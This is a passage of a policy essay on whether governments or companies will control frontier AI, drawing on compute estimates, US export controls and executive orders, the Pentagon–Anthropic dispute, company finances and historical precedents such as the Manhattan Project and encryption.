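Some countries have paid for models trained from scratch. One can estimate the compute this took from the number of parameters the model uses at each step and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data:

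training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

The South Korean model A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for each token. Training it on about 10 trillion tokens therefore took about 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. The table compares it and three earlier models with company models from about the same time.

| Publicly supported model | Public contribution | Training compute | Company model | Training compute |
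|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | French supercomputer | 4 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | Abu Dhabi research institute | 4 × 10²⁴ | OpenAI's GPT-4, 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Apertus, 2025 | Swiss universities and supercomputer | 6 × 10²⁴ | xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | more than 10²⁶ |
| A.X K1, 2025 | South Korean grants | 2 × 10²⁴ | xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | more than 10²⁶ |

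The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates, but the gap has clearly widened, from about sixfold in 2022 to more than fifteenfold in 2025. A.X K1 used at most 1,536 chips, while Colossus had 130 times as many of the same generation. The table reflects effort better than model quality, because developers have learned to get more from each calculation.

Falcon 180B scored about 70 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. That matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, but GPT-4 had scored 86 per cent six months earlier. Falcon was one of the strongest models anyone could download at the time, so a determined small state could get fairly close to the frontier in 2023. Keeping up since then would have required a much larger budget.

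Companies led the work on some of these models. Hugging Face organised the volunteers who made BLOOM, and a consortium led by SK Telecom, which bought its own chips, developed A.X K1. India's $1.1 billion AI program similarly supports a model by the start-up Sarvam, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*.

The US national laboratories have more computing power than most countries, but they have mainly used it for science. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program under which the Department of Energy is to connect the laboratories' data and supercomputers in an AI platform for research. The department then signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the program depends on frontier companies rather than competing with them.

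A month before the order, the department had announced that Nvidia and Oracle would help build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. At Epoch AI's usual conversion rate, those chips are about 250,000 H100 equivalents, a seventh of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Open-weight models and China

A government can also get a strong model by downloading one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January, a gap similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

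A short lag makes the companies' lead less valuable to them, because customers can wait a few months and pay less. It also helps states, but they still need chips to run a released model, and they depend on someone else to train and release the next one. Epoch AI's comparison leaves out models that companies use internally before releasing them, so the real lag is probably longer.

Companies also build China's leading models. The Chinese state played a larger role in 2021, when a government-backed institute in Beijing announced Wu Dao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, though it used only some at a time. Researchers from the project later helped start private AI companies. DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, grew out of a hedge fund.

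The Chinese government still has more control over its companies than the US government has over American ones. Since 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment. State funds own shares in some developers, and in 2025 officials discouraged large companies from buying certain Nvidia chips.

Beijing's support has not made up for Chinese AI companies' shortage of money and chips. In reports listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It also estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

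Pilz and colleagues put China's share of the world's compute at 15 per cent in March 2025, counting the known supercomputers in the country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5 per cent, counting chips that Chinese companies own.

### Mythos and what governments may have in secret

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. The company considered it too dangerous for public release and at first shared it with only a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies. Anthropic said that by early June the model had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software.

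Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that US officials pressed for more federal agencies to get Anthropic's Mythos model so they could look for weaknesses in their own networks. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles discussed the model with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. The government was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to how the military could use its models. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had moved to remove the models from military work, but the NSA kept working with the company.

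In the 1970s the NSA tried to stop outsiders from publishing methods it wanted to keep secret. With Mythos, the company was restricting access and the government wanted more access. The episode suggests that many agencies had no tool as good for checking their own networks. The NSA may still have had one, since it has looked for software flaws for decades and might not share its best methods with civilian departments.

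Anthropic's lead was also likely to be short. The company had long said competitors would catch up, and the British government's AI Security Institute had already found in tests that OpenAI's ChatGPT was among the strongest models on several cybersecurity tasks.

There is no public evidence that any state has a secret model better than the companies' best. Known classified work mostly uses company models. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. That July the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Agencies may have improved these models with secret data, and outsiders can't judge the results.

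A state would have found it hard to hide an AI program the size of OpenAI's. At the end of 2025, such a program would have needed about 9 per cent of all the AI compute ever sold and 1.9 gigawatts of power, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Sales records alone can't rule out a hidden program, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the owners of a significant minority of compute only as "Other". But someone would probably have noticed the buildings and power lines. A state could much more easily hide a better training method, as GCHQ hid public-key cryptography, but it would still need a great deal of compute to use it.

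### Whether the companies are still small

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is about a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce.

The number of employees is becoming a poor measure of a company's size, however. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. An hour of an agent's work isn't necessarily worth an hour of a person's, and someone has to check it. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

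By any financial measure, the companies are enormous:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion (reported) |
| Revenue | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | $13.1 billion in 2025 |
| Spending | $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 | $34 billion in total in 2025 |

The valuations come from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) takes Anthropic's revenue and spending from its stock-market filing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) repeats OpenAI's revenue and spending figures, which were leaked to the press.

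OpenAI's president has said the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, twice NASA's annual budget. Anthropic has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity over the coming years, and must pay for about 70 per cent of that capacity even if it goes unused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet the definition of a small private group, because no known state program for frontier AI spends nearly as much as they do. They were closer in their early years, although even then they relied on wealthy backers. Much of their money now comes from other giant companies. In February 2026 OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, as it announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI compute.

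Foreign states have invested too. Sacra lists Singapore's GIC and Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among Anthropic's shareholders. Their investments don't give them control, because under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust generally chooses a majority of the board.

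## Whether states will take frontier AI over

Qatar and Singapore own shares in Anthropic without controlling it, while a government that owns no shares can still stop a company from releasing a model. Whether states take frontier AI over therefore depends more on what they decide than on what they own. There are three broad outcomes:

- *Company lead:* companies keep building the best models, and states buy access to them.
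- *State control:* a state owns the leading projects or directs what they build.
- *Spread:* many groups have models close to the best, so nobody can keep a lead for long.

A state that only decides who may use a finished model falls between the first two. The United States began doing this in 2026.

### The order of 2 June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. *Trump signs executive order for AI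 testing* points out that this is longer than a product cycle.

Formally, all of this is voluntary. The order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concluded that developers still control when they release a model. The legal website Just Security argued that compulsory licensing would need a law authorising it, and the order cites none.

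Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing law to apply export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and its publicly available version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but the controls led to the model being withdrawn from all public use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traced the decision to a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It called the decision arbitrary because officials had no agreed threshold for when a model was too dangerous. The withdrawal was temporary, and by November Anthropic was offering a newer version, Fable 5.2.

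Export controls failed to contain PGP in the 1990s because people around the world already had copies. But Fable's users had no copy of the model and used it through Anthropic, so the company could switch it off for everyone.

OpenAI soon cooperated without such an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to launch them widely. According to a CNBC report reposted in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials had begun choosing who got new models first, although the White House denied that it approved releases.

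The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can hardly refuse such requests after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.6, and the government's request delayed the model's wide release by about two weeks, so the events do not show that officials decide what companies build.

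The administration finished its detailed framework in August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview given to big companies. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

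*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) describes a division of power in which states can coerce companies, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the United States, the timing of releases is no longer entirely up to the companies.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The government had already tried to use its position as a customer to punish Anthropic. In February 2026, after the company insisted on limits to military use of its models, the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from government contracts. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic challenged the designation in court on 9 March. The administration was still fighting the case that summer.

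OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic. The department could drop one supplier because another had a comparable product ready. NASA had no replacement for SpaceX when Trump threatened to cancel the company's contracts in 2025, because no other American spacecraft could reliably carry crews. A state has less need to own an AI company when it can switch between competing suppliers.

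### Why companies might keep the lead

Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, make the best case for leaving companies in charge. Both worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They point out that nuclear weapons and space flight had no immediate commercial use, so governments had to pay for them, whereas AI already attracts enough private money.

They think this approach is reaching its limits, because companies now need electricity, foreign talent and protection against foreign spies, which only a government can provide or make easier to get. Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, has estimated that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Seventy per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021 were born abroad. In return for the government's help, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence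 agencies use their models.

SpaceX is the best precedent for this bargain, because the US government got cheap launches without owning the rockets. But NASA's money kept SpaceX alive, and AI companies depend much less on the state. The Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. With so little influence as a customer, the government has to rely more on its legal powers. It also has more to fear from theft than it did with rockets, because a spy who copies a model's parameters has the finished product and doesn't have to build a factory, as a thief with rocket blueprints would.

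Buchanan and Collins prefer wartime examples, such as the bombers Ford built and DuPont's work on the Manhattan Project. These examples fit their bargain less well, because the government chose what the companies built and paid for it.

Others oppose government control outright. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership. Yet some powerful technologies, including nuclear weapons, did stay under state control. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing American models could help Chinese competitors. The same argument helped end most controls on encryption, when foreign products were already about as numerous as American ones. The argument will be as strong for AI only if foreign models are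 good enough to replace American ones.

### Why states might take control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover in *The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to keep increasing their spending and compute until AI could do any intellectual job, which would make it decisive in war. He predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials would become frightened and the national security state would get heavily involved "in one form or another".

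So far he has been right about when officials would become alarmed, but the United States has no government project to build frontier AI. His wording is loose enough that the June order might count as heavy involvement. A stricter test would be whether the government directs the main training runs by the end of 2027.

Fear of espionage is a more immediate reason for the state to step in. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Outsiders can't check this, but if it is true, American companies may be paying for research that China gets cheaply. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation.

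*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* finds Aschenbrenner's premises believable but rejects his conclusion. It points out that electricity, aerospace and the internet also mattered to armies, yet the US government did not take over those industries. A reader replied that none of these technologies depended on a difficult step that a government could easily monitor, as the bomb depended on uranium enrichment. Large training runs may be such a step.

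According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government could use this bottleneck to control AI companies, or it could restrict who gets chips and leave the companies alone. The bottleneck therefore makes a takeover possible but not necessary.

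The comparison with the atomic bomb breaks down over ownership. The US government started the Manhattan Project itself and had no private bomb-maker to buy out. Belfield thinks nationalization very unlikely in the United States because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. Their valuations in November 2026 bear him out on the cost:

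$1.5 trillion (Anthropic) + $1.25 trillion (OpenAI) = $2.75 trillion

Grogan makes the broader historical claim that governments bring under their authority every dual-use (civilian and military) technology that changes the balance of state power. Public-key cryptography is a clear counterexample, because the US government tried for more than twenty years to restrict it and then dropped most of the controls. Grogan's prediction of a separate, classified branch of AI for national security is better supported. OpenAI's model at Los Alamos and the classified tests in the June order are both steps toward one.

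The German army's takeover of rocketry is the best historical case for expecting state control, as it shows how fast a state can act once it values a technology. But the amateur rocket builders in Berlin had already lost their donors, and the army could soon rely on a dictatorship to silence those who remained. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have plenty of money and can challenge a takeover in court.

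### Public stakes in AI companies

A government could also own part of a company. On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic did not take part. In July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give the government a 5 per cent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

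At the November valuations, 5 per cent stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth about $138 billion. That would be a large gift to the public but would give the government little say in how the companies are run. At Anthropic, for example, the co-founders would still have a majority of the votes on most matters. A stake might even make the government less willing to restrict the companies, since restrictions could lower the value of its shares.

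In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman calls for full public ownership, arguing that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. This is a reason why the government should take the companies over, but it gives little reason to expect that the government will do so.

### How much compute a national project could gather

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the United States could do if it tried. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of US economic output, and the Apollo program that put people on the Moon took about 0.8 per cent. The Apollo share would now be about $244 billion a year. They assumed three years of such spending, with 80 per cent going on hardware that gets 30 per cent better value each year. The chips would then run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 per cent of their peak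 speed:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations

Here 2.2 × 10¹⁰ is the number of calculations per second that one dollar of hardware bought in 2025, and the final 2 allows for faster, less precise arithmetic. A second method, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gave about 27 million H100 equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ calculations. Berg and Ho's final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply this power by giving the project priority.

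They estimated what was physically possible and did not predict that such a project would happen. They also warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that developers need time for smaller experiments before a very large training run.

The industry's spending on data centres has grown since and is now approaching $1 trillion a year, about four times what an Apollo-sized program would cost. The state's main advantage would therefore be its power to combine the compute that companies already have. At the end of 2025, the five largest developers were using about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, 3.5 times as many as OpenAI alone. Training compute is growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a project that pooled all five developers' compute would be only about 11 months ahead of OpenAI. This estimate is generous, because the companies would have to stop serving customers to free up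 all that compute.

### An allied project

Belfield prefers a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. He ranks this allied project against private and national ones on seven qualities. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resisting misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility.

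These rankings are his own judgements, and some of the qualities overlap. For instance, a peaceful project is also likely to avoid hostile competition. His argument about bargaining power is stronger. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, so the United States would find it hard to exclude its allies from a project that depended on them.

The Human Genome Project is an encouraging precedent for an allied AI project, because laboratories in several countries worked together and kept up with a well-funded company. But those laboratories gave their data away, while an allied AI project would have to keep secrets among governments that also compete. Belfield's own model for such a project is the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft whose foreign partners paid different shares and got different levels of access. He concedes that the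 aircraft became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

He also expected frontier training to require hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which he thought almost no company could afford. Anthropic alone has since signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity. Companies may still fail to pay such bills, but for now they don't need governments to share the cost.

### Why capability might spread

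Grogan also argues that training large models no longer gives a company a lasting lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on training a model that matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning, and anyone could download the model. The figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, so a newcomer would have to spend much more. Grogan concluded in March 2026 that AI companies' high valuations could not last. Anthropic's valuation has since risen from $380 billion to $1.5 trillion, so investors evidently still expect its lead to be valuable.

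Encryption shows how far a capability can spread, and open-weight models are as hard to recall as PGP was. But copies of PGP kept working without further investment, while open-weight models fall behind the frontier unless someone keeps paying to train new ones.

Ukraine's drones are a closer comparison because small workshops there constantly improve them. But the workshops rely on cheap Chinese parts from many suppliers, while the best AI chips come from very few.

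Spread could coexist with either of the other outcomes, since a few companies or a state might keep the best models while much of the world used versions several months old. Those older models might still be capable enough for dangerous cyberattacks. Governments could benefit from them too, because a state with a copy of a model can keep using it even if the developer objects.

### China's version of state control

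China comes closer to state control, though the state doesn't own most of its AI companies outright. In 2017 the government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Buchanan and Collins describe companies such as Tencent as part of a policy of combining civilian and military technology. The state helps them with security and has in the past given them secrets stolen from American businesses. China also produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

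The Chinese government helps its AI companies, regulates them closely, and owns shares in some. They still trail the American leaders, but they also have far fewer advanced chips, so their lag is weak evidence about whether state control works. If they caught up after overcoming the chip shortage, the argument for a government project in the United States would become much stronger.

### Leung's predictions after seven years

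In 2019, Leung used her three-phase model to predict how relations between states, AI companies and researchers would change. The table compares her main predictions with events up to December 2026.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies come under more pressure to serve defence | the Pentagon signed contracts with four leading developers and penalised Anthropic for setting limits | right |
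| Some companies sell to the state with little friction | OpenAI took on classified work as Anthropic was losing it | right |
| Legislation constrains companies more | the main federal restrictions came from the president and existing export law, while bills in Congress were still proposals | partly right |
| The state uses export controls more | Washington greatly expanded controls on chips, loosened some in 2025, then applied controls to Anthropic's models | mostly right |
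| Researchers lose political influence | company leaders handled the main disputes with the government | unclear |

Leung expected researchers to lose influence as more people trained in AI, companies turned to commercial work and governments restricted research. In 2019 this prediction went against the general mood, because employees at AI companies had recently protested against some of their employers' decisions. The prediction is hard to judge because researchers also founded and run some of the companies. For example, when Anthropic resisted the Defense Department, its leaders took a position that employees at other companies might have had to protest to get.

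She predicted directions of change but no dates or amounts, so some of her predictions were likely to come true eventually. The Pentagon had also made AI central to its strategy in 2014 and was already expanding its AI work when she wrote. Her prediction about export controls was more impressive, because few people in 2019 would have expected the US government to use them to take an American company's chatbot away from the public.

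### What to watch

The earlier cases suggest several measurable signs of which outcome is becoming more likely.

| Indicator | Cause in earlier cases | Latest reading | What a change would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of compute compared with company revenue | Berlin's amateurs fell behind when donors could not pay for the next step | Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and earned $16.3 billion in the first half | state control if costs outgrow revenue and investment; company lead if they don't |
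| State-owned compute | the German army outspent everyone else | the planned Solstice machine equals about a seventh of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 | state control if a state buys enough to train a frontier model |
| Restrictions on release | Germany banned its rocket amateurs; the US failed to contain encryption | formally voluntary, with strong pressure to comply | state control if review becomes compulsory or extends to what companies train |
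| Government share of company revenue | customers outside government helped SpaceX keep its lead | apparently small | state control if it rises sharply |
| Time open-weight models take to catch up | open publication helped whoever was behind | about four months in the first half of 2026 | spread if it shrinks; company lead if it grows |
| Cost of training a competitive model from scratch | cheap parts let hundreds of Ukrainian workshops compete | far beyond most groups | spread if it falls faster than the frontier advances |

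The first indicator deserves the closest attention because financial trouble could make a takeover much cheaper. Anthropic has committed to paying about $440 billion for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. If revenue fell short, the company might need a rescue, and the government could demand control in return. Abraham Karem similarly lost his drone company because of an unpaid loan.
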